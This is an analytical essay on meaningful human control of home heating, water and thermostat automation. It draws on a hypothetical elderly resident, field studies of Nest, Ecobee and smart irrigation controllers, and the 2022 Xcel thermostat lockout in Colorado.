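In a settlement with the FTC that needed a federal court's approval, Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million for refunds, delete videos collected before 2018 and anything it had derived from them, and adopt a security programme that included multi-factor login for staff and customers.

### One cold evening with three thermostats

Suppose Irene, who is 78, lives alone and goes to choir practice every Thursday evening. She wants to keep her heating bills low and stay well. One Thursday in January, when it is −6 °C outside, she stays home with a fever and goes to bed at eight. By morning the house has cooled to 14 °C and she is dangerously cold. This could happen with a manual thermostat, a learning thermostat or one run by a home agent.

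Irene turned the manual thermostat down to 14 °C on her way to bed, as she does every night. It held that temperature.

The learning thermostat's software has found that the house is usually empty on Thursday evenings. Its presence sensor in the living room detected nobody after eight, and the software switched to its "away" setting of 14 °C until morning.

The trouble with the home agent began in November, when Irene asked it to keep her winter bills down. It created an automation that lowers the heating to 14 °C whenever her calendar shows an evening engagement, and keeps it there until seven the next morning. This Thursday she told the agent that she was ill, was not going to choir and was off to bed. It wished her good night and turned out the lights, but choir practice was still on her calendar, so the automation lowered the heating.

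| Thermostat | Whose reasons it followed | What it missed | Who could answer for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Irene's, as she expressed them at the dial | That she was ill and needed more warmth than usual | Irene, who knows what the dial does, unless a part was faulty |
| Learning | Irene's past habits and her wish to save, as the maker's engineers interpreted them | That she was at home, in another room | An engineer who knew the sensor's limits and accepted responsibility for relying on it |
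| Agent-run | Irene's request in November, as a language model turned it into a rule | What she had said at bedtime | Someone at the agent or platform company who knew that such rules could go out of date and accepted responsibility for allowing them |

The manual thermostat satisfies the tracing condition most easily, because Irene understands it completely. Its tracking is poor, because it responds only to the dial and the air temperature. Irene can answer for the result, but this does not mean she deserves blame, since she was feverish and harmed nobody else.

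The learning thermostat could easily fail the tracing condition. The engineers know that the sensor covers one room but have never seen Irene's house. The installer has seen the house but may not know how the software uses the sensor. Irene knows which evenings she spends in bed but not that this matters. Each has part of the necessary understanding, but nobody satisfies the condition unless someone at the manufacturer is responsible for combining those parts.

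The agent had the best chance of getting the evening right because it was the only one of the three that received the information that Irene was at home and ill. If it had connected her words with its own automation, it could have kept the bedroom at 19 °C without her touching anything, which supports Umbrello's claim about automation. But she had given it only a general aim and did not know how it pursued that aim. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio warn that an undemanding definition of control counts people as in control even when they hold "very loose reins" because their plans pass through processes they do not understand. Irene's November request fits that description. A fixed minimum of 17 °C would have protected her with any of the three thermostats, and an inspector could easily have checked it.

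### Comfort as a moral reason

The original tracking condition refers to moral reasons, and a wish for 21 °C instead of 20 °C does not seem to be one. Umbrello avoids the problem by defining reasons broadly, as anything that can prompt human behaviour, such as an objective or a strategy. Veluwenkamp (2022) objects to this definition and singles out Umbrello's remarks on thermostats. In his view, a climate control system should respond to normative reasons, which can differ from what a resident intends.

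Suppose a resident comes home to a cold house and sets the thermostat to 28 °C, believing that this will warm the rooms faster. If the boiler can only be on or off, the higher setting will not speed up the heating, and the house will later be too hot. It would be better to start heating at once and stop at about 21 °C, but a thermostat that did this would disregard the number she chose. That would be a mistake if she really wanted 28 °C, perhaps to dry out a damp room, and the thermostat could not tell which she wanted without asking her.

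Comfort can still have a place in the theory if the moral reason is the resident's authority over her own home. Her preferences then matter because they show what respecting that authority requires, even if a difference of one degree has no moral importance in itself. On this reading, a thermostat that ignored a harmless preference would fail to track a moral reason, but one that questioned a dangerous setting might not. This reading also preserves Veluwenkamp's main point, because the fact that a resident has made an informed choice counts in favour of following it.

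### When the law or the maker prevails

Umbrello says that meaningful human control rarely belongs to the end user alone. A thermostat could therefore satisfy both conditions while the person who lives with it controls almost nothing. He expects the state's reasons will probably take precedence over the user's when they conflict, but he offers no ranking of his own and lists this among the tensions other scholars should examine.

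Mecacci and Santoni de Sio worried that designers would choose arbitrarily from a vague set of "relevant" reasons, and hoped their scale would give engineers an objective framework for identifying and prioritizing reasons. Umbrello warns that this claim may prove contentious, and the doubt is justified, because a reason's place on the scale does not settle its importance. The noise rule is more distal than Mary's wish for loud music but should override it, because the rule protects someone's sleep. Irene's need for warmth that night is more proximal than her wish for low bills, and it should win because her health depends on it.

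Umbrello also treats both manufacturers and states as bodies whose reasons a device should follow, but they are quite different from a household's point of view. A noise rule is public, applies to every flat in the area, and protects neighbours who have claims of their own. A manufacturer's reasons may be purely commercial. The FTC alleged that Ring used customers' videos to train algorithms without their consent, and that its terms and privacy policy buried a claim to use recordings for "product improvement and development". A camera system that supplied those videos followed its maker's reasons, but that doesn't count in its favour.

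Part of the difficulty is that the phrase "under meaningful human control" does not specify whose control it is. For Mary's music, the answer might be that she controls the volume until 11 p.m. and the law sets the upper limit afterwards. A resident could understand and contest an arrangement described that way, but could do little with an assurance that some human was in control.

### Explanations that only engineers understand

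The tracing condition requires only one person with the right understanding, so an engineer's understanding might be enough. Umbrello accepts this for Mary's assistant. He says its behaviour would be under more meaningful control if it explained its purchases, even if only to specialists who could then answer users' questions. Elsewhere in the paper he goes further and asks for explanations that suit the knowledge of whoever receives them.

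Whether a specialist's understanding helps a resident depends partly on how soon it reaches her. Mary can wait a week to find out about the broccoli, but Irene needed to know at eight o'clock that the heating was about to drop. One sentence from the speaker beside her bed would have been enough. A report that an engineer reads the following month may prevent another accident, but it comes too late to give Irene control over the heating.

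It also depends on whether the specialists act on what they know. Ring's employees had warned of the attacks, according to the FTC, but customers remained exposed. With a language model, even an engineer who found the automation and the calendar entry in a log might be unable to explain why the agent failed to connect them with what Irene had just said. Umbrello noted in 2020 that even the people behind a device do not always understand it, and a home agent may add to what they do not understand.

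### What households want to control

Umbrello concedes that he has shown only that his approach is feasible in concept, and he calls its prospects in engineering practice tentative. He asks for real case studies, ideally of a home assistant designed for meaningful human control. Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, has since worked on putting the theory into practice, but for vehicles. Field studies of families provide some evidence about homes, although the researchers were not testing this theory.

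In *Principles of Smart Home Control* (2006), Davidoff and co-authors argued that families want more control over their lives, which is different from more control over their devices. A parent can gain control over a dozen devices but lose an evening to programming them, as Mary found with her apps. In terms of meaningful human control, these families care most about their distal reasons.

For *Sabbath Day Home Automation*, Woodruff, Augustin and Foucault (2007) visited 20 American Jewish households, most of them Orthodox, and interviewed 29 people. From Friday evening to Saturday evening, these families give up direct control of their electrical devices because religious law forbids turning them on or off. They may set devices in advance. Nine households used simple timers, six used X10, a do-it-yourself system that sends signals through the house wiring, and five had an expensive custom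 system. In one house with 175 devices, the custom system sent about 5,500 on and off signals over a three-day holiday.

Once the Sabbath began, nobody could correct a mistake, and many participants valued this. Because they could not change the process, they no longer had to attend to it and were free for prayer, family and rest. The ideal response to a light that failed to come on was calm acceptance, and one man said such a failure was what God wanted.

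Woodruff and colleagues contrast this with Davidoff's view, but the two groups of families may have more in common than that suggests. The Sabbath families gave up control over their lights for about 25 hours to live as they had decided to. They chose the rules beforehand, and the devices followed them. This is also the best available support for Umbrello's claim that people can keep meaningful control without being able to intervene. But the conditions were favourable, because the families usually regained control on Saturday night and the systems mainly ran lights and kitchen appliances, whose failures were seldom dangerous.

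The study also shows that more automation does not always mean better tracking. Many rabbis permit timers on the Sabbath but not motion sensors, because a person who sets off a sensor changes the state of a device with their own body. A thermostat that detects presence responds to more facts than a timer does, but it would fail to track these families' most important reason unless that function were disabled.

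The five households with the custom system relied most on someone else to understand it. Some owners hardly knew how it worked. When they wanted a light to stay on half an hour longer, they phoned or emailed the system's developer, whom Woodruff and colleagues call Mr. Herschel. He had held long planning sessions with each family and knew their routines in detail, and he and his staff repaired faults. One client called the installation "the Herschel System". When the lights went out during a late workout, the client thought that Mr. Herschel was probably right and that he shouldn't be exercising at that hour.

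Mr. Herschel comes close to meeting the tracing condition, since he understood the system and his clients knew whom to call. His example makes Umbrello's reliance on specialists more plausible. But the arrangement cost tens of thousands of dollars or more, and a company with millions of customers cannot know each household that way. The client's remark about his workout also suggests that people may readily take a schedule as advice from someone who knows better.

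None of this shows that households in general want to give up control. Woodruff and colleagues recruited people who already used automation for religious reasons, some of them through the developer himself, and they say they are not arguing for homes without control. Almost all the participants said that automation would not be worth having without the Sabbath, and they made only limited use of it on other days. Zaidi, Karanika and colleagues (2026) described household control as a spectrum, from operating a device by hand to various kinds of control by proxy, and studied how and why people move along it in daily life. The same household may want an agent to run the heating on most days and a plain dial on an evening when someone is ill.

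## What do people gain and lose when heating and water controllers run themselves?

A household that lets software run its heating expects something in return, such as a lower bill or one less chore. In the 1990s, Michael Mozer, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, tried to calculate this trade-off. He and his colleagues fitted his house outside Boulder with more than 75 sensors and automatic controls for heating, hot water, lighting and ventilation. Mozer (1998) argued in *The Neural Network House* that home automation had never become popular partly because someone has to program it, and most people do not want to program even a video recorder. His house was meant to program itself from records of how its residents lived.

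### Putting a price on being cold

Mozer, Vidmar and Dodier, in *The Neurothermostat*, describe the house's heating controller. It tries to minimise an average cost, J:

J = lim (κ→∞) 1/κ × Σ [ e(uₜ) + m(xₜ) ]

The sum covers κ ten-minute intervals, numbered t. The decision uₜ is whether to run the furnace during interval t, and e(uₜ) is the cost of the energy. The state xₜ is the indoor temperature and whether anyone is home, and m(xₜ) is the residents' "misery", also expressed in dollars.

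Suppose a heating controller weighs energy savings against the resident's discomfort. Lowering the heating by 3 °C for four hours saves 6 kWh, worth €1.80 at €0.30 per kWh, but exposes a resident at home to 12 degree-hours of discomfort (3 °C × 4 hours). If the software values discomfort at €0.10 per degree-hour, the total is €1.20, which is less than the saving, so it lowers the heating. At €0.20 the total is €2.40, so it leaves the heating alone. With the same house, weather and energy price, the decision depends on the value assigned to discomfort. The outcome changes at €0.15 per degree-hour, and the resident may never have seen the value the software uses.

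The controller also has to estimate whether anyone will be home. If discomfort is priced at €0.20 and there is an even chance that the house is empty, the expected discomfort falls to €1.20 and the controller turns the heating down after all. This is the better choice on average, but it leaves anyone who stayed home cold.

Mozer's controller repeats a calculation of this kind every ten minutes:

1. It estimates the chance that someone will be home during the next two hours, from the time, the day of the week and recent comings and goings.
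2. It predicts the indoor temperature for every possible sequence of 12 on-or-off decisions.
3. It adds up the expected energy and misery costs of each sequence and selects the cheapest.
4. It carries out only the first decision, then starts again.

A heating controller has to predict when people will come home because houses warm up slowly. According to Mozer and colleagues' figures for their house, the furnace needs about an hour to raise the temperature from 18 °C to 22.5 °C when it is freezing outside. If the system starts heating only when someone opens the front door, they will wait about an hour for the house to warm up.

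Residents of the house could turn a setpoint up or down on a control panel. The slides of *The adaptive house* describe these corrections as training signals that taught the system to predict what people would want. The system also took gas and electricity prices into account to keep energy costs down.

Mozer and colleagues priced misery by asking how many hours of work a person would lose in a day spent at home at 5 °C below the temperature they wanted, then multiplying the answer by an assumed hourly salary of $28. The first degree of difference costs nothing, and beyond that the cost rises with the square of the remaining difference. For a resident who would lose one hour of work, being 3 °C too cold costs about 19 cents an hour. Being 6 °C too cold costs $1.17 an hour, more than the 71 cents it costs to run the furnace for that time.

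They then compared the controller with simpler methods, using eight months of records of one resident's movements. When they assumed one lost hour of work, the controller's combined cost was $6.77 a day, against $7.85 for a constant 22.5 °C and $8.12 for a thermostat that lowered the heat during usual working hours. When they assumed three lost hours, the figures were $7.05, $7.85 and $9.74. The scheduled thermostat had the highest cost because the resident kept irregular hours and was often home when the heat was lowered.

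People often told Mozer and colleagues that their lives were too irregular to predict. In tests with invented schedules, the controller's forecasts were still more accurate than assuming that nobody would come or go, with about a quarter less error on the most erratic schedule.

All these heating results came from simulations. The movements in the final comparison were real, but the temperatures came from the same model of the house that the controller used for planning. The simulated resident also felt exactly as much discomfort as the formula predicted, which is unlikely to be true of real residents.

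### What the price leaves out

Valuing discomfort by salary disadvantages residents who have no salary, though the method looks neutral. Irene, the 78-year-old who came down with a fever on choir night, earns nothing, so the formula would value her discomfort at zero and never turn on the furnace. Nobody would choose such a setting on purpose, and a designer could easily replace salary with another figure. But any figure involves a judgement about how much a person's comfort is worth, and the resident may not be the one who makes it.

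The curve also describes an average person. Mozer and colleagues based its shape on studies of how many people in a building feel uncomfortable at a given temperature. A cold bedroom that is only unpleasant for a healthy adult is dangerous for a feverish old woman, and the danger does not rise smoothly with discomfort. Setting a higher price on misery would help, but a large enough saving can outweigh any finite price. A fixed minimum temperature protects her better because the software cannot go below it to save money.

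The formula sets misery to zero at any temperature when the house is empty, which leaves out the needs of pets and the risk to water pipes. It also does not count monitoring as a drawback, although the controller depends on a detailed record of when the resident comes and goes. A resident who disliked being monitored could not express that by turning the dial.

In terms of the tracking condition, the controller responds to the reasons its designers have given a numerical value, and does so more consistently than a busy person would. It learns about other reasons only through corrections, which show that someone wanted a different temperature but not why. Mozer concluded from living with the system that an adaptive home must teach its occupants how it works, so that they can act sensibly when it fails.

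### Living with a learning thermostat

The Nest, the first learning thermostat to reach a mass market in the United States, went on sale in late 2011 for $249, when an ordinary programmable model cost $30 to $40. It built a schedule from about a week of the owner's adjustments and kept revising it. If its motion sensor detected nobody for about two hours, it switched to an energy-saving "away" temperature.

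For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 people in 19 households during 2012. In ten of the households, one person also kept a diary for three weeks. Of the 19 people mainly in charge of the thermostat, 18 were men. Most participants were affluent and good with technology, so they were probably among the people most likely to get on well with a learning thermostat at the time.

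Most of the owners liked the Nest, though largely for its screen and phone app. One woman had found her old thermostat so confusing that she wore a sweatshirt indoors in summer instead of touching it. With the Nest, she changed the temperature herself. Another owner kept a tablet by the bed and used it to turn up the heat before getting up.

Nine participants, many of them with regular habits, said the Nest remembered their settings well enough. Eight said its learning did not work well. One man had turned the temperature down for his visiting pregnant daughter, who disliked hot weather, and the Nest kept turning it down after this was no longer needed. He had been pleased with the device six months earlier, but now he told the interviewers, "I feel like I've lost control over it," and was thinking of removing it.

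His complaint closely fits the tracking condition. The Nest responded to his dial adjustments but had no way to represent his reason for making them, which was that he had a guest. Another owner called his Nest "arrogant" because it changed a temperature he had just chosen for the evening.

The Nest's "away" function made mistakes both when people were home and when they were out. A man working at home found the room at about 80 °F (27 °C) because the sensor had not detected him and the thermostat had reduced the cooling. He switched the function off. A week later he discovered that the air conditioning had been running all day in an empty house. He regretted it, but still did not trust the function enough to turn it back on. In four of the ten diary households, the Nest wasted energy because it did not detect that everyone had left.

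Yang and Newman did not measure savings, and many of their participants could not tell whether they had saved anything. One suspected that playing with the device had cost him an extra $300. Several had expected the software to find an efficient schedule but found that it mostly memorised their adjustments, which they had made for comfort.

These results are for the first version of the Nest, which has changed since. Yang and Newman thought that extra sensors would improve its guesses but that some would still be wrong, because some preferences change and some events are too rare to form a pattern. The man with the pregnant daughter could have explained his situation to a person in one sentence. A home agent can at least take in such an explanation, although Irene's agent did nothing useful with the one she gave it.

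### Three thermostats and a changing price

The Nest owners only had to teach the thermostat their habits. If the price of energy changes every half hour, a thermostat also has to learn how much warmth its owner will give up to save money. Mozer derived that number from a salary.

Alan, Shann and colleagues (2016), in *It is too Hot*, tested three ways of getting it from residents directly. For four weeks in early 2015, 30 households in one British city heated their homes with an experimental thermostat. Prices followed a past month of the UK wholesale market, between 5p and 35p. Each household received a budget of £100, lost part of it for every hour the boiler ran, and kept what was left. Alan and colleagues assigned ten households to each design:

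- **Manual.** The resident set sliders that fixed a temperature for each level of price.
- **Direct learning.** The software worked out the sliders from the resident's adjustments. Each press of the plus or minus button counted as one more piece of evidence, so it could take several presses to move the setpoint by half a degree.
- **Indirect learning.** The thermostat went straight to the temperature the resident asked for, held it for an hour, and then returned to what it had learned.

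All the interviewees, who came from 26 of the households, were happy for a thermostat to respond to prices on their behalf, though one man said that overriding it should be "very straightforward". They were glad to hand over this work, since nobody could have followed 48 prices a day by hand.

They still found their own ways to use the prices. A teacher moved her morning heating from about 6:45 to 6:00 because she had noticed energy was cheaper before seven. Others put on a jumper when energy was expensive. When the price fell to 5p, one woman pressed the button that gives an hour of extra heat, which made sense for her but used more energy.

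The third design was meant to spare people the complexity of the algorithm, but its users were more likely to misunderstand it. Several thought it was learning what temperature they liked at certain times of day, as a Nest does, when it was learning only what they would pay for. This matters because people correct a device according to what they think it is doing. For example, someone might turn the heat down every night at ten to teach the device their bedtime, but it would instead learn how much heating they were willing to pay for at that hour's price.

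The software, by contrast, had information only on the price and the chosen temperature. It had none on sleep, cooking, visitors or the weather outside, all of which affected what people wanted. One woman came home to a house that was far too warm because energy was cheap. Another was freezing and thought the heating had broken, until she saw that the price had reached 35p. She then raised the lowest temperature the software could choose. This correction worked because the screen showed her the cause and let her change the setting.

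Households with indirect learning spent an average of £30 of their budget, compared with £55 in each of the other two groups. But Alan and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the designs in use, temperature or savings. Each group had ten households, which differed in insulation and habits, so the study could have detected only a very large effect. It therefore cannot establish which thermostat saves most, and its interviews are the useful part.

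### Do automatic thermostats save energy?

In *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022) studied enough households to measure savings properly. In 2012 and 2013, recruiters at malls, markets and festivals in California signed up 1,385 homeowners interested in a smart thermostat. The researchers offered a random half a free Honeywell model with professional installation, and about 73% of that group ended up with one. The other half kept their existing thermostats. The researchers tracked meter readings from both groups for 18 months and adjusted for homes that were offered the device but never had it installed.

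The thermostat ran a schedule the resident entered, accepted changes from a phone, and showed how the household's settings compared with those of similar homes. It also learned how quickly the house warmed and cooled. Engineers' models predicted it would cut total electricity use by 1.3% and gas use by 4.0%. Measured electricity use fell by 0.09% and gas use rose by 1.70%, but neither change differed reliably from zero.

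The gas figure is the stronger of the two because it is far enough from the prediction that chance is an unlikely explanation. For electricity, the margin of error is about 4% of average use either way, so a true saving of 1.3% is still quite possible, although Brandon and colleagues say their most detailed model rules it out.

To find out what had gone wrong, Brandon and colleagues examined almost four million records of heating and cooling events from 372 of the homes. On average, residents had programmed schedules in line with official advice on efficiency, but they overrode them nearly 1.7 times a day, usually towards a setting that used more energy. Homes with efficient settings saved about as much as the engineers had predicted. Brandon and colleagues caution that the settings may not have caused these savings, because people who choose efficient settings may differ from others in many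 ways. The records also stop in January 2013, so they mostly cover the first months with the new device, when people are likely to play with it.

Brandon and colleagues compare people who override their controllers with patients who fail to take their medicine. The comparison is fair if the only aim is to save energy, which matters to the 170 energy providers that, by the researchers' account, were subsidising these devices. But a person who is cold at nine in the evening may have a good reason to depart from a schedule she wrote in September. Her override uses more energy, but it also makes the heating respond to a reason the schedule did not include. Part of the energy that engineers count as lost was therefore used to keep people in control of their heating.

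*Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices* (Blonz, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result with a different kind of automation. Electricity in Ontario cost more at certain hours, and households rarely find it worth the trouble to follow such prices. Resources for the Future's *Savings versus Comfort*, written by a member of the team, calls this trouble an "attention cost". In 2019 the thermostat maker Ecobee released a feature that automatically adjusts the temperature to the price. The researchers arranged for randomly chosen customers to be encouraged to switch it on, and studied more than 2,100 users in the Toronto area, all of whom already owned a smart thermostat.

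The automated feature that Blonz and colleagues studied reduced air conditioning during the afternoon hours when electricity was expensive. Homes became warmer than their residents preferred, mainly where someone was usually home during the day, but residents seldom overrode the feature. Blonz and colleagues infer that customers will accept a little discomfort to save money.

Some probably would, but a low number of overrides could also mean that people did not notice the change, blamed the weather, or did not know they could undo it, and the count alone is not enough to tell which. It also matters who became uncomfortable. People at home on a weekday afternoon include the retired, the ill and parents of small children. They have to put up with the heat to get the saving, while a couple out at work gets it with almost no discomfort.

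Georgia Tech (2024), where one of the trial's researchers works, announced potentially large reductions in household electricity use and costs. The trial's registration, *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Pricing* (Blonz, 2021), describes small changes in each household's demand that could add up to large savings in the cost of supplying electricity. The registration's description is more modest and probably better, since a grid benefits a lot when thousands of homes each use slightly less at the same hour. The researchers registered the trial in 2021, after it had finished, so the entry is not evidence that they chose their measures beforehand.

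Newer trials have returned to Mozer's method of planning ahead with a model of the house, which engineers now call model predictive control. Researchers at Purdue University tried it on a heat pump in a single 1920s house. According to Purdue University's *Let go of the thermostat*, the aim was to use less energy at the same level of comfort. ACHR News' *Predictive Heat Pump Thermostat Could Reduce Energy Bills* reports that over 40 days the house used 19% less energy than in a comparable part of an earlier winter. The researchers checked comfort with a formula and short surveys of the occupants, who could still change the setpoint but mostly left it to the computer.

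*Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) tested predictive control in the field against reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions work best. Compared with the existing controller, reinforcement learning saved 22% and predictive control saved 20%. But reinforcement learning also left occupants slightly less comfortable, which accounted for some of its extra saving. When the researchers adjusted for the difference in comfort, predictive control did better.

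| Study | Compared with | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozer and colleagues | A constant 22.5 °C, in simulation | Energy plus priced misery | Daily cost 10–14% lower |
| Brandon and colleagues | Similar homes with their old thermostats | The whole home's electricity and gas | No detectable saving |
| Blonz and colleagues | Ecobee owners who received no encouragement | Cooling at expensive hours, and discomfort | Less cooling, warmer homes |
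| Purdue University | The same house in an earlier winter | Energy over 40 days | 19% lower |
| *Comparative Field Deployment* | The existing controller | Energy and comfort | 20–22% lower, at some cost in comfort |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each device replaced. A household that already turns the heating down at night has little left to save. Ecobee's advertised saving of up to 23% is relative to a home kept at one temperature all the time, and counts only the energy used for heating and cooling. Brandon and colleagues used real homes for comparison and also counted the energy used by the refrigerator and lights, which makes any percentage saving smaller.

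The devices also save in different ways. Predictive control can reach the same temperature for less money by running a heat pump at better times, so nobody has to be colder. Ecobee's feature moves cooling away from expensive hours, which makes the home somewhat less comfortable. A scheduled thermostat saves only if its schedule uses less energy than the resident's previous settings and the resident keeps to it. A claim that smart thermostats save 20% is hard to interpret without knowing which of these methods a product uses.

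People overrode the controllers nearly twice a day in California but rarely in Ontario, perhaps partly because the Californians were correcting a whole day's schedule all year round, whereas the Canadians faced a small change for a few hours. Overrides of changes that a utility makes during a grid emergency are different again, because the company's reasons then matter too. Everyone in these studies either volunteered or owned the device, so the results don't show what would happen in a home where the landlord had installed it.

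### Gardens, leaks and hot water

Water controllers promise similar savings. The best-known evidence on irrigation comes from Mayer, DeOreo and colleagues (2009). *Evaluation of California Weather-Based "Smart" Irrigation Controller Programs* covered about 2,300 homes and other properties where water agencies had helped to introduce controllers that adjust watering to the weather. After adjusting for differences in weather, the study found that outdoor water use fell by about 6% on average after installation, but rose at roughly four in ten sites.

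Water use can rise because the controller supplies as much water as it calculates the plants need. An owner who overwatered the lawn will save water, but one who watered too little, and did not mind some brown grass in August, will get a green lawn and a bigger bill. The controller tracks the weather far better than she did, but it has no information about how much brown grass she will accept.

This also means that a water agency would save more water per controller by offering them to the heaviest users, who have more waste to remove, than by offering them to everybody, since some people are already frugal. For a single household, last summer's bill is a better guide to how much it would save than the average saving.

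Automatic leak shut-off can prevent floods, but a prevented flood is hard to observe in any one home, so insurance records from many homes are useful evidence. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, a data company, studied more than 2,000 American homes that had installed Moen's Flo valve, working with the valve's maker. It reported in 2020 that paid insurance claims for water damage fell by 96% in the year after installation.

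A reduction of that size is probably at least partly real, since closing the main does stop a leak. But people often buy such a valve because they have just had a flood, and most of them would not have had another the next year anyway. A trial that gave valves to a random half of interested homes would remove this problem. Insurance records also omit the harm caused by false alarms. Because the valve closes before anyone can object, that harm depends on how quickly someone can reopen it, and it may be serious for a resident who needs running water for medical equipment.

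For hot water, the slides of *The adaptive house* claim that turning down an electric tank when nobody needs it could save 25%, and that moving most of a home's electricity use to off-peak hours could save 20–40%. These are estimates of potential savings, which Mozer's furnace simulations do not test. A tank suits automation because it stores heat, so the software can warm it at night and residents won't notice unless the shower runs cold. The software needs a fixed minimum temperature here too, because of *Legionella*.

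### Effort, skill and the wish to decide

Automation saved the people in these studies some work but also created new work. The man whose Nest failed to detect him walked past it once an hour for the next six hours to make sure it registered his presence, even though he had switched off the "away" function. Another owner played with the dial for a week and found that the schedule his thermostat had learned was "all over the map." He erased it and from then on limited himself to three changes a day to avoid disrupting the software's learning.

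Most people do not keep this up. *Making Sustainability Sustainable* (Yang, Newman and Forlizzi, 2014) followed up the earlier study of Nest owners. According to Alan and colleagues' summary, people used the thermostat less over time and missed chances to save energy. A good automatic system should also lead people to adjust it less, so from outside it is hard to tell whether a household has stopped checking because all is well or has stopped checking and is wasting money.

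None of these studies measured whether residents became less skilled at managing their heating. The interviews suggest that their skills could improve or decline, depending on what the device shows. One Nest owner saw in his energy history that the air conditioning was running ten or more hours a day. He raised the setting by one degree, and the running time fell to six or seven hours. In the British trial, people tried out settings and watched the estimated monthly cost change before choosing one, and a retired man checked that figure every day until he felt almost fixated by it. Both men learned something about their homes that they could not have learned from a plain thermostat. A controller that made the same adjustments without showing them might have saved as much, but its owner would have learned nothing to use when it failed.

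Letting people choose how much to delegate may also affect how responsible they feel for the outcome. Alan and colleagues describe two earlier trials of a software agent that chose a household's electricity tariff each day. Users could let the agent choose alone, give it partial autonomy, or choose for themselves, and they could switch at any time. The ten people in the first trial were willing to hand over some decisions but wanted to stay in control. The 12 users in the second trial, which lasted six weeks, took responsibility for bad results when they could freely adjust the agent's autonomy.

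This is encouraging for the tracing condition, but it could also be convenient for a manufacturer, because a user who has a switch may blame herself for a failure she could not have foreseen.

The man who raised his air conditioning setting by a degree was less comfortable afterwards, but he told Yang and Newman that he did not mind because it was his "conscious decision". Homes in Toronto also became warmer in the afternoon, and their residents had agreed, perhaps without much thought, to a feature that would do this. Mozer's formula would assign the man and the Toronto residents the same misery for the same temperature. But people may feel a loss of comfort quite differently when they chose it themselves than when software chose it on their behalf.

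## Who is in control, and who is responsible, when a company can change the settings?

The Ecobee owners in Toronto had switched on a feature that followed a published price. In demand response, the utility itself often decides when to change the settings and by how much, and sends the change to thousands of homes at once. A thermostat's manufacturer can also alter how it works, or stop supporting it, years after the sale. Residents usually agree to both powers in the terms and conditions, long before a company uses them.

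### How a utility changes a thermostat

Xcel Energy, a utility that operates in several American states, runs a programme called AC Rewards, in which customers let it adjust their air conditioning when the grid is short of power. An event in this kind of programme usually goes as follows:

1. The customer enrols a smart thermostat and accepts the terms. In Colorado, Xcel gives a bill credit of $100 for joining and $25 for each year of membership.
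2. The utility expects a shortage and notifies the thermostat company. For a Nest, Google's servers then send the thermostat its new setpoint.
3. The thermostat may cool the house beforehand, so that it stays comfortable for longer.
4. When the event begins, the thermostat raises the setpoint. Google tells Xcel's customers to expect a change of up to 4 °F (about 2 °C).
5. A resident who feels uncomfortable can turn the dial or use the app, which ends the event for that home.
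6. Afterwards the normal setpoint returns, and the air conditioner works harder for a while to cool the house down again.

Xcel's 2019 terms for Minnesota also allow the thermostat to switch the air conditioner off and on in alternating 15-minute periods. Under those terms, another company, AutoGrid Systems, supplies the software that manages the events. Colorado Springs Utilities, which runs a similar programme, says the thermostat's manufacturer controls the device on its behalf. A resident whose living room is getting warmer may therefore have trouble finding out which company to call.

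### The Colorado lockout

On 30 August 2022, with the temperature around 90 °F (32 °C), Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning at his partner's house in Arvada, near Denver. The thermostat, at 78 or 79 °F (about 26 °C), displayed a message that an "energy emergency" had locked the temperature. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that he had always been able to override such events, but this time Xcel had locked the thermostats of 22,000 customers for several hours. Dozens of people complained on social media, and some reported temperatures of 88 °F (31 °C) in their homes.

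9NEWS's *Xcel took over thermostats of thousands of customers for the first time* reports that the programme had 22,190 members in all of Colorado, so the figure of 22,000 is probably the number of customers whose thermostats Xcel locked. Fewer people must have tried to change the temperature and failed, since some were out and others will not have noticed.

Xcel said that it had never locked the thermostats before in the programme's six years. A generating unit in Pueblo had failed unexpectedly while hot weather was increasing demand for cooling. The company added that it was not selling electricity to other states at the time. Such sales would have made the emergency look like a business decision. Emmett Romine, a vice president at Xcel, told Denver7 that the programme was voluntary and that customers had agreed to give up some control in return for savings and a more reliable grid. He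 conceded that an event was "a bit uncomfortable for a short period of time".

Customers had agreed to something like this. 9NEWS reports that Xcel's website told them they could opt out at any time, except on rare occasions when a system emergency triggered an event they could not override. The company's Minnesota terms more precisely distinguish "Voluntary Events", which customers can leave, from "Mandatory Events", which they cannot. Under those terms, Xcel may call a mandatory event only if the grid's reliability authorities declare a Level 2 alert, meaning that a supplier can no longer meet its customers' expected needs. Xcel must also notify customers by email. In Xcel Energy's *Data Request No. 2-5* (2019), the company told South Dakota's regulator that customers there could not opt out of mandatory events either.

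Talarico nevertheless said he had no idea that Xcel could lock the thermostat. He had learned how the programme worked by using it, and turning the dial had ended every earlier event. Xcel's advertising does not correct that impression. On an enrolment page online in August 2026, Xcel promises customers "complete control" and the right to leave "any event, any time", and does not mention emergencies. On its page for Xcel customers, Google tells Nest owners they will always be in control, then warns of "critical" events without explaining whether the dial still works during one. If Xcel can still lock thermostats, these promises are untrue during the rare emergencies when it does.

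The lockout satisfied the tracing condition better than many failures of household technology. People at Xcel knew what they were doing, and a named executive explained it to the press within days. The thermostats also tracked a reason that most residents share, since hardly anyone wants the grid to fail. But they did not track the facts in each house, so the lock was the same for an empty house at 78 °F as for one at 88 °F with a sick person in it. Irene, whose heating dropped while she had a fever, needed a minimum temperature. In Colorado, a maximum temperature would have protected someone like her by unlocking the thermostat when the house became dangerously hot.

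The available figures do not show that the lockout slowed recruitment, but they are a weak test because most of the months they cover came before it. Xcel Energy's *2022 Third Quarter Colorado DSM Roundtable Update* (2022) reports more than 6,300 new participants in AC Rewards between January and September, over 1,000 of them after the programme opened to Nest owners that summer. The update's entry on the programme does not mention the lockout.

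### How often residents override

Residents can override the thermostat changes made during ordinary demand response events. Sarran and colleagues (2021), in *A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events*, examined 6,389 connected thermostats in North America during the summer of 2019. A typical event began at about three in the afternoon and lasted three hours. The overall override rate was 12.9%, and the utilities lost roughly the same share of the power reduction they had expected.

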